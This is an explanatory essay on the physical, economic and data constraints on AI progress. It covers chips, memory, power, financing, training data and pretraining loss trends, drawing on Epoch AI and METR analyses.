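# Physical and economic limits on the pace of AI and science, and what they mean for the risks and rewards of AI

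## What can slow AI, and the three ways a slowdown can work

Companies need chips and electricity to build AI, scientists need laboratories and patients to test what it suggests, and firms, courts and hospitals need time to change how they work. A friction (some writers say headwind) is anything outside an AI system's own ability that slows its development or its effects. Economists and computer scientists disagree about how much frictions matter. The answer bears on how soon transformative AI could arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and on how much danger is worth accepting to get it.

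AI can be slowed in these ways even though its abilities are growing quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of software task that a model completes about half the time, measured by the hours a human expert would need. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for the best model in January 2026 and about twelve for one measured by early March. By November the figure was roughly a working week and was doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). In METR's own account of the November results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that such abilities are getting harder to measure. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, AI agents now finish 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours,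 up from 23% in March, according to a Russian trade-press report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). AI is weaker at judgment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

### Where friction acts

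Friction can slow AI while companies are building more capable systems, while people are using those systems to make discoveries and products, or while everyone else is taking up the results. These three stages are adapted from an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which treats AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity. The essay uses "invention" for new AI methods, "innovation" for the products people make with them, "adoption" for one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and "diffusion" for the wider spread of its use through society. Adoption and diffusion meet many of the same obstacles, so it is simplest to treat them as one stage. Scientific discoveries fit best with products in the second stage, because both usually require work outside the computer.

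Building a more capable model takes chips, power, data and a lot of money. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that all of these can keep growing to the end of the decade. It lists what could most credibly break the trend: a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, or a change in how people produce AI, such as handing much of the research to AI. That last change would speed up the trend, and it has begun. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and estimated that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* relays METR's best guess that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

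Even when an AI is capable, turning its work into results can take time. After a model designs a promising molecule, chemists still have to make it, and doctors have to give it to patients and wait. Epoch AI expects that any drug to win approval through clinical trials by 2030 is already in development, and that by then physical research will have advanced proportionally less than digital research. Mathematics and software should gain the most because they need few experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. The cars also improved through repeated rounds of driving and collecting data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how much driving each round could add.

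Once a product exists, people still have to adopt it. Doctors learn when to prescribe a new drug, insurers decide whether to pay for it, firms rearrange jobs and legislatures amend rules. *AI as Normal Technology* matches a different measure to each stage of progress: benchmarks (standard tests of ability) for AI methods, "uplift" studies (which test whether professionals work better with a tool than without it) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic statistics for the deeper adaptation of organizations. A record benchmark score is therefore little evidence that any hospital has changed its routines.

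The stages affect one another. Revenue from users helps pay for the next generation of chips, so slow adoption can slow the building of AI. In the other direction, Epoch AI expects that abundant digital research would give people strong incentives and more resources to overcome the physical bottlenecks. But fast progress at one stage need not speed up the others. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects would be slow even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast.

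### Delay, slower rate and ceiling

A friction can delay growth, slow it or cap it, and knowing where the friction acts does not tell us which. Suppose that, without friction, AI would raise a country's output tenfold between 2030 and 2040, or about 26% a year, and that output would then level off. A ten-year *delay* would move the whole rise to between 2040 and 2050. A *slower rate* could spread the same tenfold gain over thirty years, at about 8% a year. A *ceiling* could let output grow at full speed from 2030 but stop the growth permanently once output had doubled, in 2033.

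| Output, with 2030 = 1 | 2033 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No friction | 2.0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Delay of ten years | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 | 10 |
| Slower rate (thirty years) | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 10 |
| Ceiling at double | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

By 2060 the delayed country and the slow one have both arrived where they would have been anyway, so only the ceiling makes a permanent difference. Early data could mislead a statistician in 2033, because the country heading for a ceiling looks exactly like the one with no friction, while the country facing a delay looks as if AI had failed.

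In 2040 the slow country and the capped one are almost level, at 2.2 and 2.0, but the slow country is still growing by 8% a year while the capped one has stopped growing.

The same difficulty arises in economic models. The January draft of Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) simulated several futures. One ended in explosive growth. In another, machines never took over a small set of tasks, and growth eventually fell to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks. For the first 75 years, output per person was much the same on every path. Jones and Tonetti have since revised their numbers, but the difficulty does not depend on the exact figures.

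A single institution can also cause more than one kind of slowdown. Drug trials, for example, cause a delay if each one runs for five years, because every drug then arrives five years late. They also cause a slower rate if there are too few patients to fill them, because fewer drugs get through each year.

### How well one input can replace another

Whether a scarce input slows progress or caps it depends largely on whether something plentiful can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that if one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a buyer who wants the most output for a fixed budget will raise the ratio of the cheaper input to the other by σ percent. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero because nobody wants more than one left shoe for each right shoe,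 however cheap left shoes become. For perfect substitutes, σ is infinite, and buyers take whichever is cheaper.

If the elasticity of substitution between two inputs is below 1 and one input stays fixed, output is limited no matter how much the other input grows. That limit disappears when the elasticity is 1 or above.

Take a laboratory that makes discoveries from two inputs, experiments (K) and thinking (L). The usual formula for its output, Y, is

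Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of experiments, and ρ (rho) expresses how easily the two inputs replace each other. In the general version, K is capital and L is labor. To convert between the two notations, use σ = 1/(1 − ρ) or, equivalently, ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses ρ, while Jones and Tonetti use σ. When ρ is exactly 0, the formula is undefined, and its limit, Y = K^a × L^(1 − a), is used instead.

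Now let AI multiply the laboratory's thinking while the number of experiments stays the same. With a = 1/2, and with both inputs and output starting at 1, output becomes:

| ρ | σ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 5.5 | 50.5 | no limit |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

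The limits arise because, when ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows, leaving only a^(1/ρ) × K. Forethought gets the same ceilings of 32 and roughly 6 for AI research, with computing power in place of experiments. The ceiling also depends on the weight a. At ρ = −1 it is 1/a, so it would be tenfold rather than double if experiments had a weight of one tenth.

A small difference in σ matters little at first but enormously as the amount of thinking grows. With ten times the thinking, a laboratory with σ = 1 produces 3.2 times its original output and one with σ = 0.83 produces 2.8 times, a gap that measurement error could hide. With unlimited thinking, the first laboratory's output has no ceiling, while the second's stops at 32 times the original. Empirical estimates of σ often fall below 1. Forethought cites Oberfield and Raval's figure of 0.7 for capital and labor in American manufacturing,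 which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. It is far from obvious that this figure applies to research, or to an economy full of AI.

A σ below 1 doesn't guarantee a permanent ceiling either, because the limit rises as the scarce input grows. If the number of experiments grows by 3% a year, so does the most that the laboratory can discover. Trammell and Korinek give the general rule that when inputs are strong complements, output ends up growing at the pace of the slowest-growing one. A scarce input that never grows therefore puts a ceiling on output, while one that grows slowly only lowers the growth rate. If machines later learn to supply the scarce input, the shortage may only delay growth. Trammell and Korinek also caution that substitutability can change over time, so people who accept the formula can still disagree.

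### Two disputes

Writers disagree about whether frictions do more than delay the effects of AI. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) comes closest to treating them as a short delay. It forecasts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, a rate that many writers would call explosive. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects slower growth because of weak links, which are tasks that output cannot do without and that improve slowly, but argues that the effects can still be very large even if they take 30 years instead of 5. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* is more pessimistic, and treats bottlenecks as a reason to doubt that AI will transform the economy at all. No forecast settles the dispute. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2023 assessment by Erdil and Besiroglu, who gave about even odds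 that growth would speed up at least tenfold if AI able to do all cognitive work arrives this century.

The other dispute is whether frictions change the balance of risk and reward. If they hold back both cures and catastrophes, a society may face much the same choice as before. If they hold back mainly the cures, there is less reason to run a risk for them now, and the acceptable risk (the highest probability of catastrophe at which launching an AI system still has a better expected outcome than not launching it) may be lower. Narayanan and Kapoor think that benefits and risks both come mainly from putting AI to use, which suggests that slow adoption would restrain both. Jones thinks that weak links slow the benefits and may speed up the dangers. Growth has to wait until machines can do nearly every task, but an attacker needs to break only one link. An AI with superhuman skill at software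 could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before the rest of the economy has changed.

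## Chips, electricity and investment

Epoch AI's confidence that AI companies can keep building until 2030 dates back to a forecast from August 2024, which is now old enough to check. Companies had been using about four times as much computing power each year for their largest training runs, and Epoch AI concluded that physical limits probably wouldn't stop this growth before the end of the decade. It forecast that by 2030 a company could train a model with about 2e29 operations (a 2 followed by 29 zeros), where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. That is about ten thousand times the roughly 2e25 operations used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

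### The 2024 forecast, and growth since

Epoch AI examined four possible limits: electricity, chips, training data and latency, meaning the unavoidable delays within the computation itself.

The estimate for electricity started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had just trained on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including its share of cooling and networking, so the whole run needed 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2e29 operations would take 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Power would then have to rise only about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts). Utilities' plans implied that American data centers would have about 30 GW for AI by 2030. The biggest company might use a quarter of that, about 8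 GW, for one run if it linked data centers in several states.

Epoch AI projected the output of the factories that make memory for AI chips and package the finished chips. That output had been growing by 30% to 100% a year. In the middle projection, companies would have the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips for training, though the true number could be four or five times higher or lower. For data, Epoch AI started with the roughly 500 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) on the web, added images and video, and allowed for filtering and for using the same material several times.

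Latency limits training because a model learns in steps, each on a batch of data, and one step has to finish before the next begins. Within a step, the data has to pass through the model's layers in order, and larger models have more layers. A company with more chips can use bigger batches to take fewer steps, but beyond a certain size bigger batches help very little. At some scale, a training run would take too long no matter how many chips the company bought.

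| Constraint | What Epoch AI estimated for 2030 | Largest training run it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 to 45 GW for one company | 2e28 to 2e30 operations |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | shortest possible time per training step | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Electricity looked likely to limit AI's growth first, followed by chips. Epoch AI also thought electricity supply would be easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry has many suppliers and has added 100 GW before, while a few firms control the hardest steps in making chips.

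Growth has kept up so far, as far as outsiders can tell. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute had risen about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known run in its summary, for xAI's Grok 4, used 5e26 operations. Fourfold annual growth from the 2024 record would have reached only about 2e26 by Grok 4's release in July 2025. At fourfold growth, the 400-fold increase from 5e26 to 2e29 would take a little over four years, until late 2029. A lack of training data has not stopped the growth either. Leading companies now disclose very little about their training runs, so these figures provide almost no evidence about 2026.

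The world's total supply of AI chips is easier to track, and it is growing more slowly than the largest runs did. According to Epoch AI, new computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in the rush after ChatGPT's release. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The 2024 study projected that a single run of 2e29 operations would need almost that many.

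### The chip shortage

An AI chip is several pieces of silicon joined together, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the supply of the three most important components. *Logic dies* do the arithmetic. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones by printing circuits on silicon discs called wafers and cutting the wafers up. *High-bandwidth memory* stores the model's numbers and feeds them to the logic fast enough to keep it running. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory in stacks. *Advanced packaging* places the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections. TSMC does most of this too. The logic for a chip leaves the production line about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and packaging follows about 8 weeks later.

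A company with plenty of logic dies but no memory has no finished chips to sell. More of one part can hardly make up for a shortage of another, so the scarcest part limits output. When suppliers fix that shortage, the next scarcest part becomes the limit.

Advanced packaging ran short first. From late 2024 to early 2025, four American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. TSMC responded by expanding that capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, according to figures Epoch AI took from industry analysts. This was faster than the 60% annual growth TSMC had announced when Epoch AI made its forecast. The four designers' share of the capacity then fell to 80–85%.

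By then memory had become the main constraint. The designers' share of high-bandwidth memory jumped in early 2025 and kept rising until they were taking nearly all of it. Part of the jump came from new American export controls, which closed the Chinese market after Samsung had shipped about 7 million stacks to customers there in December 2024 alone. The rising American share is therefore weaker evidence of scarcity than it looks. Stronger evidence is that all three suppliers had effectively sold out and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Each new chip also needs more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the earlier H200. Epoch AI reports that the shortage should last through 2027.

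The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI breaks the costs down by quarter:

| Component | Four designers' share of 2025 supply | Share of component cost, early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | about 12% | 14% | 13% |
| High-bandwidth memory | over 90% | 52% | 63% |
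| Advanced packaging | over 90% | 19% | 15% |

(Smaller parts, such as those that deliver power, make up the rest of the cost.)

Logic chips could be the next bottleneck. They have limited AI less so far because phone and personal computer makers use most of the supply, and an AI company can outbid them instead of waiting for a new factory. Apple bought about 90% of TSMC's most advanced output in 2023, which shows how much one rich customer can take. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that AI's potential computing power would rise about tenfold if TSMC gave it all of its advanced wafers. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves to the same advanced process that phone makers want. Once AI has taken most of the wafers, any further growth will need new factories, which are expensive and need highly specialized staff.

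Each of these shortages on its own causes a delay. Packaging, for example, was tight for less than a year before TSMC caught up. But the shortages have followed one another so closely that together they act more like a lower growth rate. Capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year, and demand might have supported more, though it is hard to say how much. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modeled how fast the world's newest Nvidia chips could run a large open model, checked its estimates against 111 real runs, and found that the supply of AI output was growing about 3.4-fold a year. Demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year, judging by the number of tokens that Google and other providers process. Token counts are a crude measure of demand, because a token from a small model costs far less to produce than one from a large model. But prices also suggest that demand is outgrowing supply.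 Renting an AI chip for an hour cost about 30% more by May 2026 than at the start of the year.

Chip designers have also found ways to get more work from the same silicon. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on moving data in and out of memory, so better memory and faster links between chips can help a lot even when arithmetic speed improves less.

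### Electricity

Generating enough electricity for AI and getting it to the data center are two different problems, though people who say that AI is running out of power often treat them as one.

Generating electricity is cheap compared with buying chips. In the 2024 study, a gas power plant cost about $900 per kilowatt, or around $2,500 with carbon capture. An H100 cost about $17,000 per kilowatt it used. Building and running all the power plants for its chips would have added about 20% to a company's hardware bill. Epoch AI expected this to reach 40% by 2030, because the price of computing falls faster than its use of electricity, but a company that has spent so much on chips still has good reason to pay extra to power them. A gas or solar plant can take less than two years to build.

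Connecting a new power plant to the grid takes longer than building it. New American plants were recently waiting an average of five years for permission to connect. A long-distance transmission line takes about ten years, often because of political opposition, and a new transformer can take two years to arrive. A data center with its own gas plant avoids much of this, but it still has to wait for turbines and may need a new pipeline. Spending more shortens these waits much less than it shortens construction. Some American towns have also voted against hosting data centers.

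The delays are the best argument for treating power as the binding limit. Fortune (2025) relayed a warning from the bank Goldman Sachs that a fragile grid could severely choke the growth of American AI, and contrasted it with China, where the technology analyst Rui Ma had found people treating the supply of energy as a "solved problem". Anthropic expects American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028 and thinks the country's energy system is badly prepared for it, having hardly had to grow for two decades. (Anthropic buys a lot of this power, so it has an interest in governments treating the matter as urgent.)

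Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI disagreed in a December 2025 essay on America's power problem. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarizes their thesis as "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think." The prices above make this plausible, since buyers who can afford several times the normal price of electricity can pay for slower, dirtier or less convenient ways of getting it.

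Growth since 2024 also favors them. The 2024 study put AI data centers in North America at about 3 GW at the end of 2023 and assumed growth of about 47% a year, which would have given 6.5 GW two years later. Epoch AI estimated that running all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW. It multiplied each chip's rated power by the number sold, and then by 2.5 to account for servers, cooling and other equipment. The United States has most of the world's AI data centers. If it had even half of the 30 GW, power for AI there grew more than twice as fast each year as utilities' plans had suggested it could. The comparison is rough because some of those chips did not yet have a data center to go into, but that alone can't explain the gap.

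The largest single sites have grown quickly too. Epoch AI ranks sites by the power available to their computers, excluding cooling. In August 2024 the largest was Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, with 237 MW. By June 2026 it was xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with 946 MW, about four times as much. A trend line through all six records in that period shows a doubling about every ten months. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has since passed Colossus 2, with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is more than the city of San Diego uses on average, and already within the range of 1 to 5 GW that the 2024 study projected for a single campus by 2030.

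Plans for the next two years look slower. The largest site on the list, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in May 2028. Starting from 946 MW in June 2026:

2,263 / 946 = 2.39 = 2^1.26

So the record would double 1.26 times in 23 months, or about once every 18 months. On the trend of the previous two years, the largest site in May 2028 would have about twice as much power as Fairwater.

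This could be the first sign that a lack of power or money is holding companies back. It could also come from the way Epoch AI makes its list, which includes a planned site only once construction has begun. A site started in early 2027 may well be finished by May 2028, but a list made in 2026 can't include it. Sites can grow very fast once they are under way, as Colossus 2 did when it went from 239 MW to 946 MW in eight months. The list also covers the United States better than other countries. On the other hand, builders miss deadlines, so some of the listed sites may open late. Epoch AI believes it has found most of the likely record holders through 2028, but it calls the planned sites weak evidence of a slowdown at most. The earlier trend is also uncertain, because it is a line through six points and one power estimate in five is probably off by a factor of more than 1.4.

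Even if growth in the record for power slows, growth in computing power will slow less. AI hardware gets about 40% more efficient each year, and the record for computing power at one site has been doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Companies can also spread a training run over several sites, as Google reportedly did for its Gemini Ultra model. The 2024 study considered data centers joined by an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber, long enough to link the main American ones, and found that signal delay would not be the limiting factor for a run of 2e29 operations. Power shortages have determined where companies build and have delayed particular projects, but it is hard to find evidence that they have yet slowed overall growth by much.

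### Money

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion for the full year, most of it on chips and data centers. In January, Wall Street had forecast about $485 billion in AI spending for the year, according to Reuters figures cited by The Next Web (2026).

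Microsoft had money to spend on data centers that weren't ready. It spent $45.2 billion in the quarter instead of the planned $50 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity it had ordered, according to a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also spent less than analysts expected, but it still plans to spend more than $300 billion in 2027.

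The companies can no longer pay for all this out of the cash they bring in. Epoch AI found that capital spending by the five largest builders (Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle) was growing by about 70% a year, while cash from their operations was growing by about 23%. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Google, Meta and Amazon together did spend $45.2 billion more than they took in, whereas a year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, a Ukrainian report on figures from the Financial Times. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over, less than half of what it would have taken to offset the others' shortfall. All of them still report profits, because accounting rules spread the cost of a chip over the years it is in use.

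The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after they published these results, and Alphabet's shares fell 13%. Shares in the smaller companies that rent out AI chips had already been swinging for weeks because rising interest rates made investors wonder whether these companies could keep borrowing. The fall then spread to chip companies. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that an index of them lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

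Orders for chips held up much better than share prices. On November 17, Nvidia announced that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion (*Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, Xinhua, 2026). This figure reflects slightly earlier demand, because customers commit to chips well before Nvidia delivers them. A fall in share prices would affect data centers later and indirectly, by making it more expensive for companies to raise money by selling new shares and by making lenders more cautious.

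The five big builders increasingly depend on lenders. They issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Bank of America forecasts $1,163 billion of capital spending in 2027, about $163 billion more than the companies' operations will bring in, according to the same Italian report. The Information argues that capital is becoming the main bottleneck, citing Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs up to $50 billion.

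In August 2026, before the shares fell, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argued that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Its test case was Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Anthropic did not have the money, but investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys AI chips designed by Google and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the loan. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip supplier Broadcom will cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt. Other lenders put up about $15 billion for five data center projects, and Google guaranteed part of the rent.

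The interest rates give some idea of how nervous the lenders were. They asked for 5.75% on the largest part of the loan that Broadcom guarantees and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it does not, though part of the difference is because the unguaranteed lenders are repaid last. It is striking that anyone lent billions at 8.5% to so young a business, but most of the money came with a guarantee from a supplier that depends on the same boom. If demand for AI collapsed, Anthropic might stop paying just when Broadcom's own sales were falling, and the guarantee would be worth least when lenders needed it. The Anthropic deals therefore show that finance was available in a good year, but they are much weaker evidence that it would be available in a bad one, which the autumn's share prices have made easier to imagine.

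### Why spending has to slow

The size of the economy sets a longer-run limit. In May, Epoch AI estimated that worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. If that spending kept growing by 70% a year while the world economy grew by 5% a year in money terms, it would reach about 4% of world output in 2029, 7% in 2030 and 11% in 2031. The money would have to come from other investment or from consumption, a shift that could not continue for long. The strain would come sooner in the United States, since $1 trillion equals about 3% of its economy.

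Slower growth in AI spending would itself slow American economic growth. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, cited by Epoch AI, estimates that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. That contribution came from spending that rose each quarter, so spending that held steady at a high level would add nothing further.

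The way past this limit is for AI to make the economy grow much faster. Epoch AI pointed out in a 2024 study that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, so investors could sensibly spend trillions on machines that did a good part of the work. That gives investors a sound reason to continue, but it does not help them pay the bills before the machines can do the work. Whether AI would speed up growth that much is a separate question.

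The limit should start to take effect around the end of the decade, perhaps gradually. For now, the leading companies can grow faster than the world's supply of chips because others still use most of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. Their recent spending roughly fits these growth rates. Anthropic's has been growing about fourfold a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's about threefold.

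With hardly anyone left to take chips from, AI companies could expand their computing power only as fast as the world makes chips. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the world's spending on AI to more than double every year, even with better chips, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. The timing of the slowdown could easily shift by a year or two. Faster chip production would delay it, and a credit squeeze could bring it forward to 2027.

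Progress would also continue after spending levels off. A company that spends the same amount every year keeps adding to its stock of chips, and each year's chips are better than the last. Computing power would still grow, though far more slowly than several-fold a year. How much this slows AI progress depends on what researchers, human or artificial, can do with a stock of chips that grows so slowly.

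## Training data, and AI research on a fixed stock of chips

A company that cannot buy many more chips can still build better models by finding better training data, or algorithms that get more out of the data and chips it already has. Many researchers used to expect that companies would run short of human writing to train on before they ran short of chips.

### The shortage of human text

Language models start with *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next token in a large collection of mostly human-written text. Each generation of models needed several times as much text as the last, and the supply of human writing grows much more slowly. In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI forecast that companies would probably use up the best text before 2026. By 2024 they thought ordinary web pages were more useful than they had assumed, and they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. Both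 times they assumed that companies would keep enlarging their collections at the same pace with public human writing.

OpenAI instead paused the growth of its pretraining runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, used less computing power for pretraining than GPT-4.5 had. It attributes the pause to a lack of chips and to methods that needed less computing power. OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A pretraining run on the old trend would have used around half of them for three months, when the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

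The most important of the cheaper methods was *reinforcement learning* on tasks with checkable answers. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and the company adjusts the model so that the reasoning behind the correct answers becomes more likely. One mathematics problem with a known answer can yield thousands of attempts to learn from, and nobody has to write them. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the new emphasis on reinforcement learning.

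Reinforcement learning helps most where somebody has built a good checker. Epoch AI looked for the same acceleration in four measures and found none in the one based on WeirdML, a coding test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at conditions like these. Even so, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that more reinforcement learning on top of companies' existing pretrained models could produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a shortage of human text would hardly slow AI research.

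Companies can also have models write new text for pretraining. A model can turn a muddled web page into a clear explanation, or write exercises along with solutions that a program can check. But a model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output gets worse, because its mistakes build up and rare patterns disappear. Synthetic text therefore works best where people or programs can throw out the bad examples.

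Better training methods let models learn more from the existing text. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as they can. Between May 2024 and mid-2026 they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two on the same hardware, a 33-fold gain over 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Part of the gain came from needing less text. At one stage, entrants had already cut the training text from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion.

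All of these remedies use chips. Companies have to run a model to generate thousands of attempts or write synthetic text, and they have to train test models to find out whether a method saves data. So a company that is short of text can now compensate by spending more on computing, but that makes it more dependent on the supply of chips.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published unusually direct evidence about pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives test results for the company's models since GPT-3.5. The test measures how well each model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts the code in OpenAI's internal codebase. OpenAI has never made this code public, so its staff can be fairly sure that no model has memorized it, as they explain in remarks that Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*.

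The score, called *log-perplexity* or simply *loss*, is an average over all N tokens in the test:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37% (e^−0.99). GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91 and gave it 40%. A recent model has a loss of about 0.76 and gives it 47%, and Pachocki reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began once OpenAI upgraded to that model.

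METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to the loss results, leaving out a model that OpenAI uses only internally. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. If the later rate continues, loss will reach that range within about half a year of the 0.76 model.

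The earlier rate was low partly because OpenAI's pretraining had almost stood still, so the jump does not show that AI progress has become seven times faster, or that AI caused the change. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, attributes the jump to OpenAI fixing its pretraining after two years of failing to scale it up, then applying two years of accumulated human research and a stock of unused computing power all at once. OpenAI's own account is similar. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. OpenAI may not be able to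 sustain the faster rate if it came from catching up.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which affects the average, but that was in 2024, so it can't explain a bend in 2026. Microsoft has also tested one of its own models on OpenAI's code, dividing the text in the same way, and reported a loss of 0.819. That is close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol and well below that of GPT-4.5, which makes it less likely that the improvement comes from how OpenAI tests its own models.

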